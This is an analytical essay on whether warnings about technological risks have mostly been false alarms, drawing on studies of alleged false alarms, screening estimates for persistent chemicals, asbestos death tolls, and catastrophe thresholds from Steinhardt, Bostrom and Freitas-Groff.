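Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to this kind of argument in 2024 with a parody: someone once wrongly thought that halibut were not fish, so AI must be a fish. One groundless fear shows only that some fears are groundless. It would be slightly better evidence if the speaker had picked it at random from all past fears, but people who cite coffee went looking for a fear that came to nothing. Alexander therefore asks for a count of both needless panics and neglected dangers. He admits that his own side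 sometimes argues the same way. Some people who worry about AI like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to start one.

Coffee is also a poor example of a groundless fear. Kings and queens worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander points out that people did organise in them, including before the French Revolution.

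### Two kinds of mistake

A false alarm is a warning that authorities acted on, but the risk turned out not to exist. If the risk was real and they failed to act, it was a missed warning. The table shows how the two are related.

| | Authorities acted in time | Authorities did not act in time |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | Heeded warning (thalidomide in the United States, where regulators kept the drug off the market) | Missed warning (asbestos) |
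| The risk was not real | False alarm (saccharin) | Ignored error (coffee as a cause of pancreatic cancer) |

People who say that alarms usually prove false are claiming that most warnings are wrong. Comparing false alarms (wrong warnings that authorities acted on) with missed warnings (right ones they did not act on) does not test that claim, because it leaves out the wrong warnings they did not act on and the right ones they did. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 warnings, of which 700 are wrong, and authorities act on 5 per cent of the wrong ones and half of the right ones. That would produce 35 false alarms and 150 missed warnings, more than four times as many, even though most of the warnings were wrong.

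### A count of alleged false alarms

The most thorough attempt to count false alarms comes from Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Two of the three researchers updated the work for the European Environment Agency in 2013.

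Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, set two conditions for counting a case as a false alarm. First, a regulatory authority must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Ordering more research does not count, nor does a company's own decision to withdraw a product. Second, later evidence must give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They took this phrase from the UN's climate panel, which defines it as 67 per cent or more. To judge each case, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the WHO, then for national reviews, then for individual studies.

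| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | There was a hazard, and people or wildlife were exposed to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | No authority acted on the warning | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | Critics considered one harm and overlooked others | 7 | Nuclear power |
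| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism in cured meat |
| False alarm | Both conditions hold | 4 | Saccharin |

The four they accepted have little in common:

- **Swine flu.** In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu strain similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. The American government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the government suspended the programme after reports of a rare nerve disease among people who had received the vaccine.
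- **Saccharin.** In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on this sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it does not have this effect in people.
- **Food irradiation.** American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no further uses until the 1980s, when reviews found such food safe to eat.
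- **Southern corn leaf blight.** After this plant disease ruined much of the 1970 maize crop, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more in 1971. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Saccharin is the only chemical among the false alarms, and the flu and the blight were natural diseases rather than technologies. The study therefore found just one false alarm of the kind defenders of industrial chemistry complain about. Hansen and Tickner also argue that the authorities mostly acted sensibly on what they knew. That is convincing for saccharin, since nobody in 1977 could have known that the way it causes cancer in rats does not apply to people. It is less convincing for swine flu, because one government adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, and a British experiment on six volunteers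 had found the virus to be mild.

### Asbestos, DDT, PCBs and Teflon on the list

All four substances appear among the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed. They classified DDT, PCBs and asbestos in schools as real risks, asbestos in hair dryers as an unregulated alarm, and Teflon, a PFAS, as undecided.

The American Council on Science and Health helped to put all of these chemicals on the list of 88 cases. Its *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997) has chapters on DDT, asbestos in schools and asbestos in hair dryers, and the 2004 edition added PCBs in farmed salmon. The list's PCB entry comes from a book by the council's founder, Elizabeth Whelan, and its Teflon entry from another council publication. The council has accepted money from industry. Of the 88 cases, 28 cite an edition of the *Review*, so the list partly reflects what one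 group of critics chose to complain about.

The evidence that DDT harmed birds and that PCBs harmed wildlife easily justifies moving those two cases. Asbestos in schools is harder to judge because, although asbestos is deadly, a pupil sitting under an undamaged ceiling panel breathes in very little of it, and careless removal can release more fibres than leaving the panel alone. A government can therefore overreact to asbestos even though the hazard is real.

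The study cannot count overreactions of this kind, because its definition depends only on whether the risk existed. Yet according to the 2007 paper, the critics worry about "over-regulation of minor risks" as well as regulation of risks that do not exist. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that whether a rule goes too far is a "highly subjective question". That is a fair reason to leave overreactions out, but it means that the count of four does not show how common they are.

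The Teflon case combines two warnings, one about the non-stick coating and one about the PFOA used to make it. Fumes from an overheated pan can kill pet birds and cause a short flu-like illness in people, but there is no good evidence that ordinary cooking on Teflon does harm. The C8 panel found that the warning about PFOA was right. The panel finished its work only months before the 2013 chapter appeared, and the chapter still listed Teflon as undecided.

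Hansen and Tickner did not decide whether the warning about mobile phones was false, because few studies had followed people for more than ten years. That was sensible, since cancers can develop slowly. In 2024 a review commissioned by the WHO found no link between phones and brain cancer, even among people who had used them for ten years or more.

### Cox's criticism

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but disputed how the researchers had sorted the cases. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he argues that they labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. In his view, they treated statistical associations as proven causes and deliberately cautious safety assumptions as measurements. They also treated the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risk from dioxin was real. Criteria this loose could count even a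 non-existent risk as real, which might be why the study found so few false alarms.

Some entries support him. The list classes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, as a real risk, although food regulators consider it safe in ordinary amounts. But other entries understate the danger. The list marks "mad cow" disease as undecided, although its human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain.

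Hansen and Tickner agree that sorting the cases involves judgement and that other researchers might place some of them differently. They say they made their method as transparent as possible so that others could repeat it, and that the large number of cases makes them confident in the main result. Transparency is a good answer to the problem, but having many cases doesn't solve it, because a criterion that makes it too easy to call a risk real distorts the result just as much with 88 cases as with eight.

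Cox's objection does not show that most alarms were false either. A risk that the study wrongly labelled as real may belong with the undecided cases rather than the false alarms. The share of false alarms already depends heavily on the undecided cases. Excluding the unregulated alarms and the two categories of misjudged complaint leaves 64 cases, of which 32 are undecided. If all 32 turned out to be real risks, 6 per cent of the 64 would be false alarms. If none did, and authorities had acted on each of them, the figure would be 56 per cent.

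### Why 4 in 88 is not the false-alarm rate

Each of the 88 cases was on the list because a critic had called it a false alarm. The study therefore measures how often those critics were right, not how often warnings in general are wrong. Similarly, if an appeal court overturns 4 of 88 convictions, that does not tell us what share of all defendants are innocent.

The list leaves out true warnings that nobody disputes, such as the one about thalidomide, and mistaken warnings that everyone has forgotten. Nobody knows which group is larger, so the list could understate or overstate how reliable warnings have been.

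Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their count does not support that comparison, because they did not search for missed warnings in the same way. The European Environment Agency's 2001 case studies do not support it either, because they mostly covered known disasters. The agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms but received none they considered suitable. That is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, since critics had already published several books of possible examples.

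The chapter itself offers another explanation for the low count: authorities usually demand strong evidence before they act. American agencies must also expect court challenges, like the one the EPA faced after it tried to ban asbestos in 1989. An agency that seldom acts will cause few false alarms, even if many of the warnings it receives are wrong.

Warnings that people heeded are also hard to judge, because successful action removes the evidence that it was needed. Ozone depletion is among the 88 alleged false alarms. Countries phased out the chemicals responsible, so the worst forecasts did not come true, and someone looking only at the outcome could conclude that the danger was never serious. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on correcting programs that stored years as two digits. Few systems failed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster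 or were largely unnecessary.

### Two samples of old warnings

A fair test needs a list of warnings compiled without regard to how they turned out. "The Doomers Were Right" instead takes fears that people often cite as foolish and argues that most of them came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, for example, and books did make people less inclined to memorise long poems. Its other examples are fears about easier divorce, Dungeons & Dragons, and television's effect on reading.

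The essay is a useful reminder that people often call a warning false without checking, but algon33 picked the examples by hand and judges them generously. A prediction that coffee houses would destroy society, for example, counts as largely right because they helped some rebels meet. algon33 concedes that these fears were often vague and wrong in detail, and that most of the changes did more good than harm. Nearly all the examples also concern customs and values, where people disagree about what counts as damage, whereas a chemist can measure the PCBs in an eagle regardless of anyone's opinion of them.

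Allan Mazur, a researcher at Syracuse University, used a better sample. He took 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971 from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Resources' review of Mazur's 2004 book. The controversies include asbestos and DDT, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*. Mazur judged each warning with about three decades of further evidence and found that 18 were valid and 13 were not.

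Mazur's figures imply that 42 per cent of the warnings were wrong, whether or not anyone acted on them. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how often such warnings are false, and it does not support the false-alarm version of the clean-record argument, which holds that they usually are. But with only 31 cases, the range of uncertainty would be roughly 26 to 59 per cent even if the sample were random. Lawless's list also covers only warnings that became public controversies, so it leaves out fears that a factory doctor mentioned once and then dropped, and any that a company kept to itself.

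Mazur also looked for ways to tell valid warnings from mistaken ones when they were issued. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from a government official or a campaign group. Warnings were also right more often when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was right.

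By these standards, Sören Jensen's discovery of PCBs in Swedish wildlife looked credible from the start, while Rachel Carson's warning about DDT did not. She wrote as a journalist and a citizen, for readers who remembered thalidomide and a false scare in 1959 over weedkiller on cranberries. The US Fish and Wildlife Service's caution about DDT in 1945 would also have seemed less credible because it came from a government agency.

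Acting on warnings could make sense even if most were false. Suppose that missing a real danger causes ten times the loss of acting on a false alarm, and that timely action prevents all the loss from a real danger. Acting is then worthwhile if the warning has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being true, or about 9 per cent. Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms tend to cause smaller losses because authorities can reverse them, as they did with the saccharin label, whereas nobody can remove PCBs from the Arctic. But false alarms can also do serious harm. The swine flu vaccinations led to some deaths, and the long delay in approving food irradiation may have exposed people to food poisoning that irradiation could have prevented.

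## How often industrial chemicals cause slow harm

Asbestos, DDT, PCBs and PFAS are famous because they did harm. A defender of the clean record can therefore accept everything known about them and still ask how many other chemicals people have used for decades without trouble. Mazur's finding that 42 per cent of warnings were wrong doesn't answer that question, because most chemicals never drew a public warning.

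### Counting the chemicals

Wang, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a Global Understanding of Chemical Pollution*, combined 22 official inventories from 19 countries and regions. They counted more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production and use, up to three times as many as earlier estimates. The Stockholm Convention's list of persistent organic pollutants has 37 entries, about one for every 9,500 registered chemicals and mixtures.

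That figure is very rough, because the two numbers are counts of different things. One entry on the convention's list covers all 209 PCBs, and another covers PFOA and every compound that breaks down into it. Two entries, dioxins and furans, are unintended by-products. The inventories include mixtures as well as single chemicals. Companies have kept the identities of more than 50,000 inventory entries confidential, and up to 70,000 more have ambiguous descriptions, so outsiders can't check roughly a third of the total.

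The list also contains only chemicals that governments have agreed to control. By October 2025, countries had accepted all 22 recommendations from the convention's expert committee, so the hard part is getting a chemical through the committee's review. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) reports that the committee failed to agree that year on a group of brominated relatives of dioxins. Up to 4,200 such compounds are theoretically possible, and most have no test data. Many members thought the resemblance to dioxins already on the list was enough evidence, but those from India, China and the Maldives disagreed.

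An unlisted chemical may therefore be harmless, or it may be unlisted because nobody has nominated it or collected the evidence. The convention also leaves out substances that cause slow harm but are not persistent organic pollutants, such as asbestos and lead, so the figure of 1 in 9,500 is closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

### Predicting harm from a molecule's structure

Chemists have not measured how long most chemicals last or how much they build up in animals. They can estimate both from a molecule's structure, which they enter into a computer model as a line of text. The model compares parts of the molecule with parts of chemicals that laboratories have tested. Researchers then check the estimates against fixed limits. The table shows the results for dicofol, an insecticide closely related to DDT.

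| Property | Limit | Estimate for dicofol |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | More than 60 days | 390 days |
| Concentration in fish as a multiple of that in water | More than 5,000 | 7,270 |
| Half-life in air, a sign of long-range travel | More than 2 days | 3.1 days |
| Concentration that harms aquatic life over time | Less than 0.01 mg per litre | 0.009 mg per litre |

Dicofol exceeds all four limits, but only the first by a wide margin. If its true half-life in air were half the estimate, it would fall below the limit for long-range travel, and an error of that size would not be unusual for this kind of model. Estimates can also conflict. For tetrabromopyrene, a chemical used in making liquid-crystal displays, two estimates of build-up were 9,520 and 555.

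Martin Scheringer and colleagues screened 93,144 chemicals in this way in 2012. *Development of a List of Potential POP Candidates for the Stockholm Convention* (Blepp, Groß and colleagues, 2012), which Scheringer co-wrote, gives the results. The models put 574 chemicals over all four limits, including most of the known persistent organic pollutants. Of the 574, the convention did not regulate 510. The 574 make up 0.6 per cent of the chemicals screened, nearly sixty times the share obtained by dividing the number of chemicals on the convention's list by the number in the world's inventories. Stricter limits reduced the number to 193, or 0.2 per cent.

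About 98 per cent of the 574 chemicals contain chlorine, bromine, fluorine or another halogen, as do DDT, PCBs and PFAS. The risk is therefore concentrated in halogenated chemicals, and an average over all chemicals understates the risk for this group and overstates it for the rest.

A chemical that exceeds the limits has the properties of a persistent pollutant, but it does no harm unless it leaves the laboratory. Only 15 of the 574 were on lists of chemicals that companies make in large amounts. Blepp and colleagues looked more closely at twelve unrecognised candidates that companies made in large amounts or were registering for sale in the EU. They found too little toxicity data to confirm the prediction for nine of the twelve, and they accepted evidence of Arctic contamination for only two. None of the few measurements that could have contradicted the models did so.

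Countries have since listed dicofol, and the PFOA listing covers two more of the twelve chemicals because they break down into PFOA. These listings give the method some support, though regulators already suspected dicofol in 2012.

### Why the screening estimates disagree

Other researchers have screened similar collections of chemicals and reached very different totals. *Screening for PBT chemicals among the “existing” and “new” chemicals* (Strempel, Scheringer and colleagues, 2012) used the EU's lower limits and did not require that a chemical travel long distances. *Screening new persistent and bioaccumulative organics in China's inventory of industrial chemicals* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) used PCBs as its benchmark. Blepp and colleagues summarise the other screens. The undated rows in the table come from work published in 2012, except for Zhang's, which was published in 2020.

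| Screen | What it looked for | Chemicals screened | Number flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 screen | All four properties | 200,000 | 12 | 0.006 per cent |
| Screen of EU pre-registered chemicals | Persistence and long-range travel, with strict limits | 48,782 | 68 | 0.14 per cent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Persistence, build-up and travel comparable to PCBs | 14,938 | 27 | 0.2 per cent |
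| Scheringer and colleagues | All four properties | 93,144 | 574 | 0.6 per cent |
| Strempel and colleagues | Persistence, build-up and toxicity | 95,000 | 2,889 | 3 per cent |
| 2008 screen | Potential to contaminate the Arctic, with lower limits | 105,584 | 4,291 | 4 per cent |

The highest share is nearly 700 times the lowest. Much of the difference arises because researchers chose different limits and properties depending on what they wanted their list for. Coverage is also a problem, because Zhang and colleagues could obtain structures for only a third of the more than 45,000 chemicals in China's inventory.

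Strempel and colleagues found that uncertainty about persistence contributed most to the uncertainty in their total. Even a fairly accurate model can produce many false positives when the property being predicted is rare. Suppose 500 of 100,000 chemicals behave like PCBs, and a model flags 90 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 450 chemicals correctly and about 498 wrongly, so more than half of its list will be false positives.

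Newer computing methods have not removed this difficulty. *Application of Deep Learning to Predict the Persistence, Bioaccumulation, and Toxicity* describes a model trained on 3,102 examples of harmful chemicals. Experts had verified 317 of them. The other 2,785 were predictions from an earlier model by Strempel and colleagues, so the new model mostly learned to reproduce those predictions, including the mistakes. Experiments could correct the mistakes, but *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods* reports that good experimental data are still scarce.

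The screens in the table can also miss dangerous chemicals, because they are designed to find pollutants like DDT and PCBs, which build up in animals. A persistent chemical that stays dissolved in water can contaminate drinking water without building up much in animals. In *Ranking REACH registered neutral, ionizable and ionic organic chemicals*, Arp, Brown and colleagues (2017) had to develop a separate procedure to look for such chemicals among 5,155 substances registered in the EU.

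The evidence suggests that between a few in a thousand and a few in a hundred chemicals have the properties of a persistent pollutant, and that far fewer are known to have done harm. It gives no reason to think that a chemical picked at random is likely to be another DDT.

### Substances, families and whole technologies

A low rate of harm per chemical is compatible with near-certain harm from chemistry as a whole. If each of *N* chemicals independently has a chance *p* of causing serious slow harm, the chance that at least one does so is

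1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of 350,000 chemicals independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious slow harm, about a tenth of the share on the Stockholm Convention's list, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one would cause it. Slow harm is rare among individual chemicals, but industrial chemistry, counted as a single technology, is a case that went wrong.

Counting by technology has its own weaknesses. It treats industrial chemistry as a single case, which is a tiny sample, and a technology with hundreds of thousands of products will almost always have a few bad ones. Saying that the technology "went wrong" also leaves out how bad the harm was and how much good the other products did.

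Chemical families lie between these extremes. At least 13 of the convention's 37 entries are organochlorine insecticides, the class that includes DDT, and most of the best-known insecticides in that class are listed. Slow harm was the normal outcome in this family, so a regulator considering another member in 1975 would have made a serious mistake by starting from the average for all chemicals.

Whether to count chemicals singly or as a group depends on the decision. An official who has to approve a single new dye needs to know how often similar dyes cause harm. A government deciding in 1930 whether to pay for long-term monitoring of factory workers and wildlife needed to know the chance that at least one of the many new chemicals would cause harm, and that chance was high. Freitas-Groff's estimate of extinction risk similarly changed ninefold depending on whether he counted inventions singly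 or in groups.

Both sides also have to be consistent about what they count. Someone who argues that past technologies have been safe is counting technologies, and cannot switch to counting individual chemicals when chemistry comes up. Likewise, a critic who counts chemistry as one failed technology cannot then add DDT, PCBs and PFAS as three more failures.

### Whether asbestos belongs in the class

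Whether asbestos counts as an industrial chemical depends on the definition, because it is mined rather than synthesised. UNITAR, a United Nations training institute, defines commercial chemicals as substances "deliberately synthetized or mined", which includes asbestos. Members of the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, also considered listing chrysotile, a form of asbestos, first in 2006, and had still not agreed to do so in 2022, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 June 2022* (2022). The Stockholm Convention covers only carbon-based chemicals, so it excludes asbestos.

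The way asbestos causes disease is a better reason to leave it out. The shape and durability of its fibres matter more than their chemical reactivity, so a screen for persistent organic pollutants could not have identified it. Someone assessing a new insulation material would learn more from other durable fibres than from 350,000 chemicals.

Including asbestos raises the count of harmful entries only from 37 to 38, but it greatly raises the count of deaths. The WHO attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos, and none of the other 37 entries has a documented toll close to that. A count of substances gives asbestos the same weight as an obscure dye. The count by technology is the same with or without asbestos, because DDT, PCBs and PFAS are enough to show that industrial chemistry caused slow harm. If asbestos does not belong to chemistry, it counts against mining or construction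 instead.

### Harms that have not yet appeared

These counts are based on the present record as if it were complete, but some harms take decades to appear, as asbestos disease did. A record that does not yet include such harms is called censored, and it looks cleaner than it is.

Suppose companies introduce 100 products over 50 years, two each year. Five of them, which go on sale in years 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45, do harm that nobody can see for 30 years.

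| Year | Products introduced | Harmful products introduced | Harmful products noticed | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 per cent |
| 30 | 60 | 3 | 0 | 0 per cent |
| 40 | 80 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 per cent |
| 50 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 2 per cent |
| 60 | 100 | 5 | 3 | 3 per cent |
| 80 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 per cent |

People notice no harm until year 35. By year 50 they have noticed two harmful products out of 100, so the apparent rate is 2 per cent, while the true rate is 5 per cent. If the number of products introduced each year had instead doubled every 15 years, only about 17 of the 100 would be more than 30 years old in year 50, and the apparent rate would be below 1 per cent.

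Counting only the products old enough to have shown harm corrects the error. In year 50, these are the 40 products from the first 20 years. Two of them are harmful, which gives the correct rate of 5 per cent. However, the sample is smaller, and with two cases out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 17 per cent.

This correction is harder to make for real chemicals, because it requires knowing the delay. Researchers can measure delays only for harms they have already discovered, which tend to be the quicker ones. They also have to look for a harm before they can notice it. Blepp and colleagues reviewed 61 monitoring programmes, networks and studies and found none whose purpose was to identify new persistent organic pollutants. Most tracked pollutants that governments had already restricted.

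### Whether newer chemicals are safer

The rate from that period may also overstate the danger of chemicals introduced today, because the best-known disasters involve chemicals that companies introduced when nobody tested for persistence. EU law now requires companies to assess the persistence, build-up and toxicity of industrial chemicals that they make or import in amounts above 10 tonnes a year. Many of the later additions to the Stockholm Convention are old products too. Chlordecone, an insecticide added in 2009, went on sale in 1958.

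The record of harm cannot yet show whether such laws work. In the example, suppose a law in year 30 had blocked the harmful products of years 35 and 45. Until year 65, the number of harmful products noticed would be the same with or without the law.

Screening offers an earlier but less reliable test. Strempel and colleagues flagged about 3 per cent of all the chemicals they examined, but 5 per cent of 2,781 on the EU's former list of "new" chemicals, those first sold after 1981. With so many chemicals, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the models may be less accurate for newer types of molecule. Companies introduced these chemicals before the current EU law, so the result doesn't show how well that law works. Blepp and colleagues judged in 2012 that companies' assessments under it were not good enough to keep new persistent pollutants off the market, though practice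 may have improved since.

Better detection can make chemicals seem to be getting more dangerous when they are not. *Advancing the Discovery of Emerging Contaminants* describes how laboratories now automatically sort thousands of signals from a sample and compare them with databases that can hold millions of chemicals. If such methods halved the delay in the example to 15 years, people would have noticed four harmful products by year 50 instead of two, so the apparent rate would double although the products were the same. The growth of the Stockholm Convention's list from 12 entries to 37 is therefore poor evidence that chemicals are becoming more harmful. Earlier detection would still do good, because it would give governments 15 more years to stop the exposure.

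Some newer products are also under suspicion. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* reports that Norway nominated the flame retardant DBDPE for review in September 2026. Manufacturers had adopted DBDPE largely to replace decaBDE, which is already on the convention's list. A nomination only starts a review, and DBDPE may still prove safer than decaBDE.

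## Whether slow harm counts as catastrophe

Asbestos kills more than 200,000 people a year, but people who say that no technology has caused a catastrophe usually mean something larger or faster. Published definitions of a catastrophe differ by a factor of 150 in the number of deaths they require, so whether asbestos counts depends largely on the definition.

### The thresholds in use

The main list in Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* covers events that killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity, with no time limit. It contains 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six episodes of forced labour and three natural disasters. His strict list, which requires 1 per cent within a decade, contains eight famines, five wars and four epidemics.

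Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of humanity dies or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. He notes that the death threshold is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 flu, as a share of the population. The economic threshold is also without precedent. The Great Depression cut output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss lasted only a few years.

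| Threshold | Share of humanity killed | Time limit | Deaths required, at the 1990 population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's main list | 0.1 per cent | None | 5.3 million |
| Steinhardt's strict list | 1 per cent | Under ten years | 53 million |
| Bostrom's devastation of civilisation | 15 per cent | None stated | About 800 million |

Bostrom chose his threshold to identify dangers bad enough to justify drastic remedies, such as mass surveillance and much stronger world government. A health ministry deciding whether to ban a roofing material has no reason to wait for harm on that scale.

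### Thirty years of asbestos deaths

*Global, regional, and national burden of non-communicable diseases attributable to occupational asbestos* (Miao, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives modelled worldwide deaths from occupational asbestos of 144,480 in 1990 and 239,330 in 2019, a rise of about 66 per cent. If deaths rose in a straight line between those years, they averaged about 192,000 a year and totalled about 5.8 million over the thirty years. That is 0.11 per cent of the 1990 world population of about 5.3 billion, just above the threshold for Steinhardt's main list.

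The margin is thin. The lower ends of the published ranges for 1990 and 2019 give a total of 4.3 million, or 0.08 per cent, and the upper ends give 7.2 million, or 0.14 per cent. Adding later years widens the margin a little. Girardi, Brauer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023*, give a worldwide figure of about 230,700 cancer deaths for 2023, which would bring the total since 1990 to roughly 6.7 million.

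The larger uncertainty is lung cancer, which accounts for 83 per cent of the deaths in 2019. The worldwide model implies about seven lung cancers for each mesothelioma, while Britain's safety regulator assumes one. Applying the British ratio worldwide would cut the thirty-year total to about 1.6 million, or 0.03 per cent. That ratio is probably too low for most countries, because Britain used a lot of amosite, which causes many mesotheliomas, while chrysotile causes mainly lung cancer. Still, asbestos reaches 0.1 per cent on this calculation only if it caused most of the lung cancers that the model attributes to it.

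The starting date also matters. Steinhardt divides an event's deaths by the population when it began. If the asbestos disaster began in 1900, when about 1.65 billion people were alive, the same 5.8 million deaths come to 0.35 per cent, even though they exclude anyone who died before 1990. This rule makes it easier for long events to qualify, including the episodes of forced labour already on the list, because the population grows while the deaths add up.

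Asbestos falls far short of the other two thresholds under any choice of date or ratio. By the same interpolation, it killed about 2.2 million people in its deadliest decade, 2010 to 2019. That is 0.03 per cent of the world's population, and about a thirtieth of the number needed for the strict list.

### Slow tolls and lists of disasters

Disaster lists like Steinhardt's record separate events, so the absence of asbestos from them is not evidence that its toll is small. The strict list excludes slow harm by definition, so it would leave out even a substance that killed 1 per cent of humanity over forty years.

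There are good reasons to treat sudden deaths differently. A country that loses 1 per cent of its people in a year may also lose its harvest, its hospitals and its government, and one disaster can bring on another. Steinhardt gives the example of the Black Death, which struck a European population already weakened by famine. Asbestos deaths do not set off further disasters in this way. They also come late in life, most often between 75 and 79 for men and between 80 and 84 for women. Miao and colleagues estimate that asbestos took 4.19 million years of healthy life in 2019, or about 17 years for each death. A famine that kills young children takes several times as many years per death.

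Anyone who counts slow tolls has to count more than asbestos. Road crashes kill over a million people a year, which adds up to more than 0.5 per cent of the 1990 world population over thirty years, and tobacco kills several times as many. Cars and cigarettes are therefore far clearer counterexamples than asbestos to the claim that no technology has killed a thousandth of humanity. A defender of the clean record could reasonably reply that people know cars are dangerous and drive them anyway. Asbestos is different because so many of its victims, such as a carpenter who sawed asbestos board in 1965 without any warning, did not know the risk they were taking.

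Leaving out deaths that accumulate slowly also affects comparisons between periods. Steinhardt counts nine famines, five major wars and two epidemics in the first half of the twentieth century, and only one of each in the second half. Most deaths from asbestos, cars and cigarettes came after 1950. Adding them would make the later period look less calm, though the decline in famine would still be real.

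Steinhardt's explanation of how catastrophes happen is also incomplete for slow harm. He argues that a cause of worldwide damage must either start at a very large scale, as a change in climate does, or have a way to reach that scale, as germs do by multiplying and people do by acting together. PCBs did not multiply, and nobody set out to contaminate the Arctic with them. They spread to most countries through ordinary trade, and wind carried them further.

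Even if harm to other species counted as catastrophe, pollution would not look like a leading cause. In Steinhardt's rough count of about 780 endangered species, habitat destruction was the main threat to about 360, and climate change, pollution and natural disasters together accounted for about 40.

### The four substances in Freitas-Groff's formula

If ten threatening inventions have not caused extinction, Freitas-Groff's formula, 1/(2*n* + 2), gives a 4.5 per cent chance that the next one will. Counting asbestos, DDT, PCBs and PFAS as four more such inventions raises *n* to 14 and lowers the estimate to 1/30, or 3.3 per cent, even though all four did harm around the world.

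The arithmetic is correct, because humanity did survive all four. But the formula counts only extinction, so a substance that killed millions changes the estimate as much as one that killed nobody. Freitas-Groff also includes only inventions that a reasonable person might have feared would end humanity. Hardly anyone feared that of products such as stain-proof carpet, so by his rule the four substances probably do not belong in the count, and the estimate should stay at 4.5 per cent.

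A different outcome reverses the direction. If an outcome has occurred *k* times in *n* cases, the general version of the formula puts its chance in the next case at

(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

The outcome here is that an invention spread worldwide before people understood its harm. For simplicity, we assume that none of the original ten inventions did. The table shows how both estimates change.

| How the substances enter the count | Cases | Chance that the next invention causes extinction | Chance that it spreads worldwide before people understand its harm |
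|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 | 4.5 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| As one technology, industrial chemistry | 11 | 4.2 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| As four separate cases | 14 | 3.3 per cent | 30 per cent |

The figure of 30 per cent is not a forecast, since the four substances are well known because they did harm. Asbestos is also a doubtful example of this outcome, because British inspectors had documented asbestosis by 1930, before most asbestos was used. Counting it as a case where the outcome did not occur lowers the figure to 23 per cent. The direction of the change is more reliable than either figure.

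The two estimates measure different parts of the same risk. For a slow harm to become a catastrophe, the product has to spread before anyone understands the danger, and the danger has to be severe enough. The four substances are good evidence that a product can spread this way, but much weaker evidence about severity, because we can't infer from four survivable harms how bad another might be.

### Whether a chemical could have done far worse

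All four substances are grey balls in Bostrom's urn of inventions, and he thinks we have avoided drawing a black one through luck rather than care. He gives an example from nuclear testing. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, they predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15 because one form of lithium in the bomb contributed to the explosion when they had assumed it would not. Bostrom points out that the 1945 calculation could have been the wrong one.

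Bostrom calls a technology "Type-0" if it carries a hidden risk that devastates civilisation by accident, and if even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead with it because they sincerely expect the benefits to outweigh the harms. PCBs in 1929 are a mild example. Even a careful world government would probably have approved them, since they prevented fires and no laboratory could have traced them in wildlife. PFOA in the 1980s is different, because its makers had evidence of harm and kept selling it. That is closer to Bostrom's "Type-2b", in which many people each have an incentive to do a little damage and the total is devastating.

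Bostrom also imagines a much worse version of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer and are also powerful greenhouse gases. If industry had needed far more of them, and their effect on the climate had been delayed and then dramatic, the world might have discovered the problem too late. He considers this less far-fetched than a climate that is extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide. The distant past provides some evidence against such sensitivity, but none about synthetic gases. In the Cambrian period, the air held about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 410 when he wrote, and complex life still evolved.

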